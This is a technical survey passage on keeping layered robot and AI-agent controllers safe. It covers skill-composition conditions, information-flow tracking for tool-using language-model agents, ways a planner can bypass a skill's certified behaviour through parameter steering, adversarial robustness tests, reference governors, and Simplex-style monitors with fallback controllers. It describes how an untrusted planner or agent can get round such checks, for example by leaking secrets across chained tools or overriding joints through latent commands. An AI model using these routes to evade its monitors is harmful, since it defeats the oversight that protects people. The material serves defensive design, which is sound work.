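Engineers can also let skill B follow skill A only if B is allowed to start in every state where A can end. Options already have start and end conditions, so the engineers only have to compare them. Suppose the hospital robot's tray skill ends with the tray on the floor against a wheel. The driving skill is not allowed to start because the wheels are not free. If no other skill can clear the tray, the robot remains safe but cannot continue.

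Matching works only if each skill runs to its end. Skill B ends after two steps at (0, 0), where A can safely start, but halfway through B the state may be (0, 2), where starting A is unsafe. A planner that may interrupt skills midway, as Sutton and colleagues allow, can therefore bypass every matched condition.

A minimum holding time prevents such interruptions. Real skills seldom remove an error completely in two steps, but engineers can still calculate how long each must run. Suppose each skill has its own measure of error, and each step of the skill multiplies that measure by at most $\rho$, a number below 1. At a switch the measure can jump, because an error that is small by one skill's measure may be large by another's. Let $\mu$ be the largest possible jump. After $N$ steps and a switch, the error has changed by a factor of at most $\mu\rho^N$, so it does not grow as long as

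$\mu\rho^N \le 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \mu}{\ln(1/\rho)}$

We can measure the error as the larger of $|x|$ and $4|y|$ for skill A, and as the larger of $4|x|$ and $|y|$ for skill B. One step of A gives $(2y, 0)$, which at least halves A's measure, so $\rho = 1/2$. Neither measure is more than four times the other, so $\mu = 4$. The formula gives $N \ge 2$, the holding time in the table.

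A timer that the planner cannot reset has to enforce the holding time. This slows the robot's reactions. If a person steps into the corridor just after the robot starts driving, the planner can't wait for the holding time to run out, so the stop skill needs an exemption. That exemption is safe only if the stop skill's certificate covers every state in which it might interrupt another skill, and if stopping runs for its own full holding time before the robot drives again.

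### Learned policies joined room by room

All these conditions assume that engineers know how each skill changes the state, but for a learned skill they usually know this only approximately. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) learn a simplified model of each skill's surroundings in simulation and prove a bound on the model's prediction error.

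The agent crosses a building of rooms while avoiding moving adversaries. The designers know the map but not what happens inside each room. For each exit direction, a low-level policy learns to leave a room that way without entering a bad state. An algorithm then computes the planner from the map and the learned models, without training it. The planner only chooses an exit each time the agent enters a room.

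The planner must remember which door the agent entered by. In one example, the policy that exits to the right works from one entrance but leads into bad states from another, where the agent has to leave by the top exit instead. Delgrange and colleagues prove that an optimal planner needs no other memory. They also show that the planner's problem is only as large as the map, however large the rooms are. A policy that leaves a room after $j$ steps has a value of $\gamma^j$, and the values of successive rooms multiply. For example, two rooms that take three steps each give $\gamma^3 \times \gamma^3 = \gamma^6$, so the calculation needs only one expected value for each entrance and exit.

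Their main theorem limits the gap between the predicted and true values of the whole controller to

$\frac{L_I + K \cdot \mathbb{E}[L_P]}{\xi_{\text{reset}}\,(1-\gamma)}$

$L_I$ is the error in predicting where the agent enters each room, and $L_P$ is the error in predicting single steps. $K$ is a constant, and $\xi_{\text{reset}}$ is the share of time the system spends in the state that resets each episode. The theorem assumes that every episode eventually resets and that the simplified models keep bad states separate from harmless ones. Training must also cover the states that the agent will meet in each room once the planner selects the skills.

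This guarantee is much weaker than the one a common barrier gives. The theorem applies to any planner that remembers only its entry door, but it limits only the prediction error, not the danger. A planner that forgot the door could still send the agent into bad states, and the model would only predict that this was likely.

The measured limits are also too loose to be of practical use. The 95% confidence bounds on step error ranged from 0.32 to 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies these figures by 100. Even for a single room, the theory allows a gap of 32 or more between two values that cannot exceed 1. The direct comparison of predictions with results is more informative:

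| Environment | Adversaries | Reached the goal | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom video game, 8 rooms | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom video game, 8 rooms | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom video game, 8 rooms | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life point | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 life points | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 life points | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

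The values are lower than the success rates because slower successes count for less. In Doom the predictions were close, but in the grid they were too optimistic, in one case by a factor of more than 40. The team trained only four policies in each environment, one for each direction, and reused them unchanged as the number of rooms or adversaries grew. An ordinary single policy struggled to learn even the nine-room grid, so dividing the task into skills helped. But with 49 rooms, the agent almost always failed.

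### A planner that learns to propose safe subgoals

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) drops the known map and lets the planner learn where it is safe to go. In its method, ITES, the planner proposes a nearby subgoal every few steps and a low-level policy tries to reach it. A network called the cost model estimates the probability that the subgoal is safe, and training rewards the planner for safer proposals. With this reward alone, the planner could learn to propose safe places behind obstacles, so ITES also uses an estimate of the total cost up to the end of the episode. The low-level policy also trains on imagined steps predicted by a learned world model.

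They tested ITES on a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes and on an arm that pushes an object. In the mazes, the designers set a limit on the average number of steps per episode that the robot may take too close to a wall.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 88% | 15.2 | 25 |
| W-shaped maze | 35% | 183 | 200 |
| Pushing arm | 42% | 12.8 | 25 |

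Most of the single-level methods in the comparison almost never succeeded, and several had low costs in the C-shaped maze only because the robot stood still. ITES is therefore an improvement, but staying within the budget can still allow many unsafe steps. In the W-shaped maze, the robot spent an average of 183 of at most 500 steps too close to a wall and still met the requirement. In the C-shaped maze, the cost was 15.2 ± 17.3. If 17.3 is a standard deviation, some runs must have exceeded the budget of 25, because costs can't be negative and values between 0 and 25 can't vary that much.

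Gorbov and colleagues also removed the low-level safety training but kept the planner's. Costs then varied more, because the robot could break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal. A subgoal specifies only where a skill should end, whereas a barrier restricts every state along the way.

ITES does not prevent a planner from proposing a dangerous subgoal, so the published averages apply only to the planners and tasks the team tested. Delgrange and colleagues can at least recalculate their prediction for a new map without retraining the skills. Only the barrier methods cover every planner, but they need an accurate model of what the skills do.

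### Reading a file and then sending a message

A company may have good reasons to allow each of the software assistant's two tools, but the assistant can use one to read a salary list and the other to send it to a stranger. Order matters here too, because sending a message before reading the list leaks nothing. Attackers can exploit such combinations. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of 20 agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool.

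Start conditions also apply to software if the state includes what the assistant has read. Sending a message is safe when the assistant has read nothing secret, but may be unsafe after it has read a secret. That state is hard to track because a secret can pass through a summary or a translation before it ends up in a message.

Information-flow control gives each piece of data a security label, passes that label to whatever the system derives from the data, and detects flows that the rules forbid, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, applies this method to language-model agents. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), it separates planning from data processing, and an interpreter tracks how values depend on one another and checks the rules at each tool call.

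Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a budget file and send the summary to a colleague. The planner writes a short program that reads the file, summarises it and sends the result. It writes this program without seeing the file, so nothing in the file can change the plan. An interpreter runs the program and labels the text as coming from the budget file. The summary gets the same label because it depends on that text. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks whether data from that file may go to that colleague. If every call passes through the agent's harness, the software that carries out its tool calls, this check applies whatever program the planner writes.

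One drawback is that the planner has less freedom in the programs it writes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL accepts only a subset of Python, without recursive functions or functions that the agent defines itself. Labels also disappear once a value enters the language model's conversation, because the model can then repeat the secret in new words. The alternative in that paper, TACIT, checks the agent's program before it runs and keeps secret content in a wrapper that the model cannot open. This prevents the model from repeating the secret, but the planner also cannot use the content to decide what to do next.

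Researchers have extended the approach. Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels when several agents work together. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Fides, which enforces labels for secrecy and trustworthiness while the agent runs, and NeuroTaint, which also tries to track influence through the language model itself.

Tracking how data influences a model is difficult, and trackers commonly miss real influence or raise false alarms. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its tracker, NeuroTaint, with Fides. In 40 cases where data influenced the agent's actions indirectly, NeuroTaint missed 3 and Fides missed 23. In 140 harmless cases where the data did not spread, NeuroTaint raised 1 false alarm and Fides raised 94. But in another 14 harmless cases, which involved several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised false alarms in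 all 14 and Fides in 9. A tracker that misses 3 cases in 40 supports only a claim about likely behaviour, since a planner could learn to use the paths it misses. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* adds that existing methods slow agents down substantially, making them less practical where speed matters.

### Policies over whole tool chains

Schneider and colleagues avoid tracing individual values. They assume that anything the agent has read may influence everything it does afterwards. Each tool has a policy that states the most sensitive data it handles, on a scale from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted, and whether it can send data outside the organisation. Before a session starts, the system combines the policies of all the tools in the chain and always keeps the strictest value:

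$C_{\text{chain}} = \max_i C_i$

where $C_i$ is the sensitivity level of tool $i$. If the result is Confidential or higher and any tool in the chain can send data outside, the system rejects the chain. Adding a tool can only make the combined policy stricter, so no planner can loosen it by calling an extra tool.

Even here, checking tools in pairs is not enough, because each tool is allowed to run only in certain zones of the network. If one tool is allowed in zones 1 and 2, another in zones 2 and 3, and a third in zones 1 and 3, every pair shares a zone, but there is no zone where all three can run. The system therefore checks the whole set at once.

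A further check, made while the agent works, uses a sensitivity level for the session that rises to match the most sensitive item the agent has opened and never falls. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads public documents and then queries salary data. The query succeeds, but when the agent tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session. It would do so even if the file had nothing to do with salaries. CaMeL could allow such an upload if the file's contents did not depend on the salary data and the labels were intact.

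Schneider and colleagues measured how many combinations their rules block, using a catalogue of 32 tools with 16 different policies. In the default mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the chain. A more lenient mode drops that requirement but still stops sensitive data from leaving.

| Combination | Blocked in the default mode | Blocked in the lenient mode |
|---|---|---|
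| Pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Groups of three policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Groups of three tools | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These figures count possible combinations, not the tasks people want done, and they depend on how this catalogue assigns sensitivity levels. They still show how much a strict rule can exclude. The email policy is incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue, so an assistant that reads files and sends email could not start a session, even one in which it would open only public files.

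Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long jobs into shorter chains and approving each separately. One session could then read the files and another could send the email. This is safe only if any sensitive information passed between them keeps its label, whether it travels in a saved note, the agent's memory or a summary the user pastes into the next request.

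## Modulation: how much control adjustable parameters give

A planner can leave a skill's certified behaviour without ever switching skills, just by changing the skill's parameters. How far it can go depends on how the skill turns parameters into motor commands. Take a skill that drives two motors and has two parameters, $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$u_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad u_2 = 2z_2$

To send 3 to the first motor and 4 to the second, the planner can set $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$. It can produce any other pair of motor values in the same way, since $z_2 = u_2/2$ and $z_1 = u_1 - u_2/2$. A planner that knows these formulas has raw control of the motors even though every command runs through the skill, so this is indirect bypass.

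Engineers can shrink the set of motor values the planner can reach by removing a parameter. If they fix $z_1$ at 0, the motor values are always $(z_2, 2z_2)$, and the closest the planner can get to (3, 4) is (2.2, 4.4).

They can also keep both parameters and limit each to values between −1 and 1. The planner can then reach only a parallelogram with corners at (2, 2), (0, 2), (−2, −2) and (0, −2). This keeps both motor values between −2 and 2, and it also rules out some combinations within that range, such as (2, −2), which would need $z_1 = 3$.

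Neither restriction by itself makes the skill safe. If the machine breaks whenever both motors run at 2 or more, the planner can still break it with (2, 2) in the limited version and with (2, 4) in the one-parameter version.

### What the rank shows

Real skills are rarely this simple, but engineers can still ask how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The Jacobian is the table of those responses, with a row for each output and a column for each parameter. For the two-motor skill it is

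$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$

and a small change $\Delta z$ in the parameters changes the outputs by about $J\,\Delta z$. The rank of $J$ is the number of independent directions in which the planner can push the outputs. Here the rank is 2, the same as the number of motors, so the planner can push them in any direction. With $z_1$ fixed, only the second column remains and the rank is 1.

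Some designers want full rank. In *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues (2018) built learned layers that a higher layer can always invert. They objected to designs, such as that of Heess and colleagues, that hide information from the lower layer, because this can reduce performance. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot first learned to move fast in any direction, and a second layer then learned to steer it through a maze. The robot finished more than four times closer to the goal than with the next best method. Invertibility helps because the upper layer can undo any lower-layer behavior that hurts the task, but it could just as easily undo behavior that keeps the robot clear of people.

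Most skills also react to the state, and we can't tell from the rank whether the planner will cancel those reactions. Suppose the two-motor skill subtracts 1 from the first motor's value whenever the robot leans. The Jacobian stays the same, because the correction doesn't depend on the parameters. A planner that observes the lean can cancel the correction by choosing $z = (2, 2)$, which again gives (3, 4).

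The planner can cancel every correction, though, only if it sends new parameters as often as the skill reacts. If it sends parameters 10 times a second to a skill that runs 50 times a second, it can set only one in five motor commands exactly. The skill computes the other four from fresh measurements, which the planner can only try to predict.

Rank also doesn't measure how strongly the motors respond to the planner's commands. If the second motor followed $u_2 = 0.001z_2$, the rank would still be 2, but a planner limited to $|z_2| \le 1$ could hardly move that motor. The singular values of $J$ measure the strength of the response in each direction, but only for small changes around one command in one state. For a learned skill, they may be quite different a moment later.

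A low rank does not prove safety either, because the planner can combine movements over time. A car's steering wheel and pedals can't move it directly sideways, but a driver can still get into a parking space beside the car by going back and forth. And if the planner can control only speed towards a bed, a rank of 1 is enough to cause a collision.

### Steering a frozen humanoid

*Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood et al., 2026) tested how much control a planner's latent commands give it over a learned skill, using BFM-Zero, a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. BFM-Zero takes a latent command of 256 numbers and produces target positions for 29 joints, 50 times a second. The command must lie on a sphere of radius 16, so the squares of its 256 numbers add up to 256.

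BFM-Zero had learned to move the whole body but had never trained on handling objects or getting past obstacles. The team froze it and searched for latent commands that would make a simulated robot do three new tasks. In the first, the robot crosses a hurdle, using it for support. In the second, it lifts a sliding shutter, passes underneath and stands up. In the third, it carries a cube to a door, presses the handle down with the cube and pushes the door open.

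The search does for 29 joints what the planner did for two motors. It first proposes a change $\Delta u$ in the joint targets, such as moving a hand. It then works backwards to a latent change:

$\Delta z = J^\top (JJ^\top + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} \Delta u$

Here $J$ has 29 rows and 256 columns, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a damping factor. Damping prevents very large latent changes in directions that barely affect the joints. The search rescales the result back onto the sphere and simulates what the robot would do over the next 0.8 seconds. It scores the outcome by physical measurements, such as the height of the shutter. After comparing 1,024 candidates, it runs the best one for 0.4 seconds and starts again from the new state.

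The team compared this with three alternatives. One searched the 256 latent numbers directly. Another added corrections to the joint targets after the controller computed them, so it could override the controller. The third kept the Jacobian step but sampled candidates differently. Each method ran with ten random seeds per task. In a second experiment, every method could retry failed steps, and the team scored candidates under varied friction, mass, motor strength and delay.

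| Search method | Hurdle | Shutter | Door and cube | All tasks, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the Jacobian | 3/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 | 30/30 |
| Latent numbers directly | 1/10 | 0/10 | 6/10 | 22/30 |
| Corrections to joint targets | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 9/30 |
| Jacobian, different sampling | 1/10 | 0/10 | 5/10 | 15/30 |

In the first experiment, the differences on the hurdle task could be due to chance, but those on the other two tasks are larger than chance would easily explain. With retries, the Jacobian search completed every run, and searches averaged between two and a half and eight minutes, depending on the task. A certificate based on what BFM-Zero did in training would not have covered any of these behaviours.

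The controller left the search a lot of freedom to move the joints. During the shutter runs, the search could achieve at least half of a requested joint change in a median of 24 of the 29 directions across the states it passed through. When the team quadrupled the damping, the median fell to 9 directions, and the number of successful runs fell from 7 of 10 to 2 of 10.

The controller still shaped how the robot moved. Swaminathan and colleagues compared the 65 task steps that both the Jacobian search and the joint corrections completed. Median mechanical power was 1.59 watts per kilogram with the Jacobian search and 2.61 with the corrections. The Jacobian search also produced less than half the joint jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes, and less foot slipping. However, the controller did not enforce the robot's limits. With every method, including the direct latent search,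 the commanded torque sometimes exceeded what the motors could deliver, and the simulated motors gave their maximum.

Letting a search override the joints gave it more control but worse results, because the overrides disturbed the robot's balance. In its best attempt to get through the shutter, the robot crawled on its torso and never stood up. A competent skill therefore makes new behaviour easier to find, and would do so for harmful goals as well as useful ones.

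All of this was an offline search in simulation. The search needs exact measurements of the scene, the ability to return to saved states and many parallel trials, so it can't run on a robot in real time. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not easily find the same behaviour. In a test on one shutter seed, a standard algorithm completed none of the first four steps in 1.3 million training steps, even when it used the Jacobian. Another humanoid controller, SONIC, was also hard to steer. Its best run raised the shutter to 0.415 metres of the required 0.75 before the robot collapsed into a low posture. This result comes from only one seed, but it suggests that some learned skills give a planner much less control than others.

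A planner doesn't need to search in real time if it can store what an earlier search found. Swaminathan and colleagues trained a separate policy to imitate one discovered movement, a climb onto a table 0.75 metres high. The policy succeeded in 96% of simulated trials with varied tables, robot dynamics and sensor readings.

### Bounding each command is not enough

*ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) already used the spherical command space to train a simulated fighter with a sword and shield. A common alternative draws latent numbers from a bell curve, which has no outer limit. A planner could then choose commands far from the centre, which are rare in training and may produce poor movement. Putting every command on a sphere removes those extremes.

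It does not remove extreme sequences of commands. Peng and colleagues found that a planner could still make the fighter jitter by changing the command sharply from one step to the next. The controller had held each command for several steps during training, so rapid changes were unfamiliar to it. They addressed this by rewarding the planner for natural-looking movement, which helps with a planner trained on that reward but does not limit any other planner. Swaminathan and colleagues later steered the same frozen controller through a door and across a gap.

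A team at ETH Zurich looked for dangerous sequences on a real robot. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that had served on the winning team in an underground robotics competition. They trained an adversary, a second learning program whose reward came from making the robot fall. It could interfere in three ways, all within ranges chosen to be realistic:

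| What the adversary controlled | Range |
|---|---|
| Walking commands | ±0.5 m/s forwards and sideways, ±0.5 rad/s turning |
| Error in the robot's sense of its own orientation | ±3° |
| Forces on the feet | ±15 newtons |

The adversary could not topple the robot with any one of these alone, but it succeeded with every combination of two. Commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3° brought the robot down on flat ground, in simulation and in reality, although the team stopped the real robot early to protect the hardware. When they reduced the errors to 2°, the robot stayed up.

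An ordinary planner controls the walking commands but not the orientation sensor. It may not need to control the sensor, because the robot's own orientation estimates were at times wrong by almost 3° during normal indoor walking, and such errors grow on slippery or uneven ground. A planner could therefore wait for a bad estimate or walk the robot somewhere that makes one likely. In a simulation on stairs, an adversary first turned the robot at the edge of a step and then made it fall.

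The walking commands might have been harmless on their own only because their range was narrow. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) describes a test in which a two-legged robot tried to walk forwards at 0.5 metres per second while random noise disturbed its velocity commands. At the highest noise levels, 0.7 metres per second and 2 radians per second, a controller trained without an adversary succeeded only 12% of the time. These failures occurred without faulty sensors or a search for the worst command sequence.

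### Ways to limit modulation

Engineers have several ways to restrict a skill's parameters, and each leaves different things possible.

| Remedy | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | the value of each parameter | harmful combinations and sequences inside the ranges |
| Rate limits | the change from one command to the next | a gradual move to a harmful command |
| Reference governor | commands predicted to break a stated limit | harms that the model or the limits leave out |
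| Fewer parameters | the directions in which the planner can push the outputs | harm in the remaining directions, or over several steps |
| Testing by search | nothing until engineers act on what it finds | anything the search missed |

The first four apply to every planner, as long as the planner cannot change them.

The simplest way to limit an adjustable parameter is to give it a range. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), a learned policy may adjust a walking robot's horizontal velocity by at most 0.5 metres per second along each axis and its body height by at most 5 centimetres. A conventional controller then computes the joint commands. Separate ranges ignore combinations of parameters. If the hospital robot's driving skill accepted both a speed $v$ and a turning rate $\omega$, a high speed and a high turning rate might each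 be harmless alone but together throw the soup off the tray. The sideways acceleration is $v\omega$, so a combined limit $|v\omega| \le a_{\max}$ would prevent this without lowering the top speed in a straight corridor.

A rate limit restricts how quickly a parameter may change:

$|z_t - z_{t-1}| \le r$

A limit on how fast commands can change would stop the abrupt changes that made Peng and colleagues' fighter jitter, but it has to be tight enough to matter. Shi and colleagues let their adversary change the commanded speed by at most 0.05 metres per second every 0.02 seconds. The adversary could still switch the command from full speed backwards to full speed forwards in 0.4 seconds, and it made the robot fall without exceeding the limit.

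Engineers must also limit the right quantity. *Model-Based Geometry-Aware Generative Optimization for Constrained Locomotion Planning* (2026) describes a humanoid whose command adapter limits how far the target position moves in each control period. This limits speed but not the change between one velocity command and the next. By itself, it would allow a command for full speed forwards to be followed immediately by one for full speed backwards, although other parts of the system smooth the commands.

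A reference governor takes the current state into account. It sits between the planner and the skill and changes a requested target, or reference, when following it would break a limit. (A safety filter on final commands acts later, after the skill has chosen what to send to the motors.) The governor relies on a set of safe pairs of state and target:

$O_\infty = \{(x, v) : y(t) \in Y \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$

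A pair belongs to this set if the system, starting from state $x$ and holding the target $v$ forever, keeps its outputs $y(t)$ within the permitted values $Y$. When the planner requests a new target $r_t$, a standard governor moves only part of the way there:

$v_t = v_{t-1} + \kappa\,(r_t - v_{t-1}), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$

It chooses the largest $\kappa$ for which the state and the new target form a safe pair. If no move is safe, it sets $\kappa$ to 0 and keeps the old target, which is still safe by the definition of the set. The limits therefore hold whatever the planner requests, provided the model is right and the system starts with a safe pair.

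Suppose a robot arm rests at 0, with a wall 1 metre away, and overshoots by a fifth of the distance it moves. The planner sets a target of 0.9 metres. Without a governor, the arm would swing towards 1.08 metres and hit the wall. The governor first limits the target to 0.83 metres, so the arm peaks at 1 metre. Once the arm has settled, the governor allows the 0.9 target, and the arm peaks at only 0.91. To make moves that start at 0 safe, a fixed range would have to forbid every target beyond 0.83.

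Schperberg, Wang and Di Cairano (2026), in *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control*, put a governor on an arm mounted on a four-legged robot. Before using the robot, they simulated a grid of positions, velocities, forces and targets and discarded every combination that led to a violation. During operation, the governor looks up the current combination and, if it isn't safe, finds the nearest stored one that is. In one example, the target position changed suddenly twice, and the governor kept the arm within its position limits. Without the governor, the arm's velocity spiked and the arm could overshoot those limits.

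The safety guarantee covers the arm but not the legs, which follow a learned policy. It is also weaker than the mathematical definition implies, because Schperberg and colleagues computed the set separately for each axis and stored only sampled points. Calculating the set for a controller like BFM-Zero would be far harder, since engineers would need to predict how a neural network responds to every command in every state.

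Removing parameters is easier, but even a few can give a planner a lot of control. Swaminathan and colleagues also steered a robot hand and arm whose learned policy takes a goal of six numbers and sets 29 joint targets, so the Jacobian's rank is at most 6. The policy's developers had retrained it for each assembly task, but Swaminathan and colleagues kept it frozen and changed only the goal. The Jacobian search completed 31 of 40 runs, including 9 of 10 that required screwing a leg onto a thread. A direct search of the six numbers completed 21. The policy coordinated the fingers, and the search could keep changing the goal during the task.

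### Testing by search, and retraining

When nobody can calculate what a skill will do, engineers can still search for commands that make it fail, but the results depend heavily on how they search. Shi and colleagues tried four kinds of random push on a simpler walking controller and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. Their learned adversary, limited to the same maximum push strength, made it fall every time. They also had 100 volunteers with a robotics background attack it with joysticks for five minutes each. Only three made the robot fall, and the fastest of them needed 4 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for an adversary restricted to similar information and reaction speed.

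The same caution applies to the shutter task. Ten direct searches of BFM-Zero's latent commands all failed, so a tester who relied on them might have concluded that the controller couldn't get the robot past a shutter. A better search showed that it could. A failed search is much weaker evidence about what a controller can do than a successful one, which proves that the behaviour is possible.

Search results can also improve the skill. Shi and colleagues retrained the ANYmal controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of the usual random disturbances. They then trained new adversaries against the improved controller. These failed to topple the robot in simulation or in reality, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood extra pushes from an operator. Retraining changed the controller's average error in following speed commands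 by no more than 0.008 metres per second on any of four kinds of terrain.

Retraining therefore made the skill more robust with almost no measured drawback, which is a better result than most restrictions on the interface achieve. But it doesn't give a worst-case guarantee. In an earlier trial, the team trained the simpler controller against pushes from only one side, and a new adversary then defeated it by pushing from the other side.

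### What restriction costs

Removing parameters reduces performance, as Masson and colleagues' simulated striker showed, and so does restricting how fast they change. In *Imitate and Repurpose*, Bohez, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2022) trained movement skills from recordings of dogs and people and penalised the planner for changing its latent commands quickly. Stronger penalties made walking smoother and less energy-intensive, but they also made the robot slower to respond to new velocity commands, so it followed them less accurately. When the penalty was too strong, the robot stopped responding to commands altogether.

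The effect of restricting the planner depends on the task. In *Leveraging Demonstrations with Latent Space Priors* (Gehring, Gopinath and colleagues, 2022), the planner chose one latent command and a model trained on human movement filled in the next ones. This helped a simulated humanoid explore. It quickly learned to visit a series of targets and achieved the best average result on stairs. But the restriction lowered its final performance on two tasks that required quick reactions, jumping across gaps and catching floating spheres with a net. Slow reactions can also be dangerous, so a limit on how quickly speed can change needs to exempt braking, just as a minimum holding time needs to exempt the stop skill.

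Engineers can make a limit less restrictive by having it depend on the situation, as long as the planner doesn't decide which limit applies. The humanoid in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) normally accepts speeds from 0.5 metres per second backwards to 1 metre per second forwards. A fast mode extends this range to 1.5 backwards and 3 forwards, but as a safety constraint it requires an explicit command from the operator. A hospital could similarly allow higher speeds in an empty corridor at night, provided the planner can't send the operator's command itself.

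## Safety filters and fallback controllers beneath the planner

A fixed speed limit has to suit the most dangerous spot in the hospital. A safety filter can be less strict, because it checks each command against the robot's current position and speed and replaces only the commands that would lead to harm. It sits below the planner and its skills, so it works the same way whichever of them produced a dangerous command. Hess, Piscol and colleagues argue in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (2026) that learned controllers need provable checks of this kind, because the methods that train them offer few formal guarantees.

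### A braking example

Suppose the hospital robot is heading for a wall 1 metre away and can brake at 2 m/s². From a speed of $v$ it stops after $v^2/4$ metres, so it can stop in time at any speed up to 2 m/s. This assumes the brakes respond instantly and the sensor is exact. If the brakes respond after 0.1 seconds, the robot travels $0.1v$ metres before it starts to slow down. If the sensor can also overstate the distance by 0.2 metres, the wall may be only 0.8 metres away.

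| What the engineers allow for | Condition | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $v^2/4 \le 1$ | 2 m/s |
| A delay of 0.1 s | $v^2/4 + 0.1v \le 1$ | 1.81 m/s |
| The delay and 0.2 m of sensor error | $v^2/4 + 0.1v \le 0.8$ | 1.6 m/s |

A worst-case guarantee must cover the case where the planner keeps accelerating until the brakes engage, so even 1.6 m/s is too fast. At an acceleration of 1 m/s² during the delay, the limit falls to about 1.5 m/s.

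### What a perfect filter does

At 2.5 m/s, the robot needs 1.56 metres to stop, so if it is 1 metre from the wall, no command can prevent a collision. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, call such states irrecoverable and give the example of a car 1 metre from a curb at 80 km/h. A filter that only checked whether the robot was touching something would always act too late. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can make a later failure unavoidable.

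A filter therefore has to keep the system inside an invariant set that contains no irrecoverable states. The largest such set is $\Omega^*$, which Oh and colleagues' perfect filter protects. For this robot, without delay or sensor error, $\Omega^*$ contains every state in which the distance $d$ is at least $v^2/4$. A perfect filter intervenes only when the planner's command would break that condition. A filter that always braked would also be safe, but it would prevent the robot from delivering trays.

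Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating this set. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives its central formula as

$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)} \inf_{t}\, \ell(x_t)$

where $\ell$ measures how far a state is from failure. For each choice of future commands $u$, the formula finds the moment when the system comes closest to failure. It then takes the choice for which that closest approach is least bad. For the robot, $V = d - v^2/4$, which is the gap that remains after the hardest possible braking. If $V$ is negative, the state is irrecoverable.

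The calculation can also include things the robot doesn't control. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes this calculation as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure and a disturbance tries to cause it. Suppose a person, not a wall, is 1 metre away and may walk towards the robot at 1 m/s. To stop before they meet, the robot must satisfy $v^2/4 + v/2 \le 1$, which limits it to about 1.2 m/s. The person can still walk into the stationary robot, so the specification can only rule out collisions while the robot is moving.

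Once engineers have calculated $V$, the filter is simple. In the version that *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) calls smooth, the planner's command passes unchanged while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, the filter selects the safe command closest to the planner's. A cruder version applies the most protective command at that point, which makes the robot jerk.

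Oh and colleagues note that calculating the safety values exactly becomes impractical beyond about six dimensions. Sue and colleagues instead learn the values by trial and error, alongside the policy that does the task. They prove that a filter with the exact values never lets the system leave the safe region. The proof doesn't apply to learned values, which are only approximate, so the team compensates by raising the threshold at which the filter intervenes.

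### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can often avoid calculating $\Omega^*$ by using a smaller set, $R$, of states from which one particular controller can keep the system safe. The Simplex architecture uses such a set. It combines an untrusted controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In a layered robot, the untrusted controller can be the planner together with all its learned skills.

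In each control period, the system goes through the following steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state $x'$ that the command would produce by the end of the period.
3. If $x'$ lies in $R$, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.
5. The fallback controller keeps control for a minimum holding time.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, write the rule as

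$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{untrusted}} & \text{if } x' \in R \text{ and } t \ge t_0 + T_d \\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$

where $t_0$ is the time of the last switch to the fallback controller and $T_d$ is the holding time.

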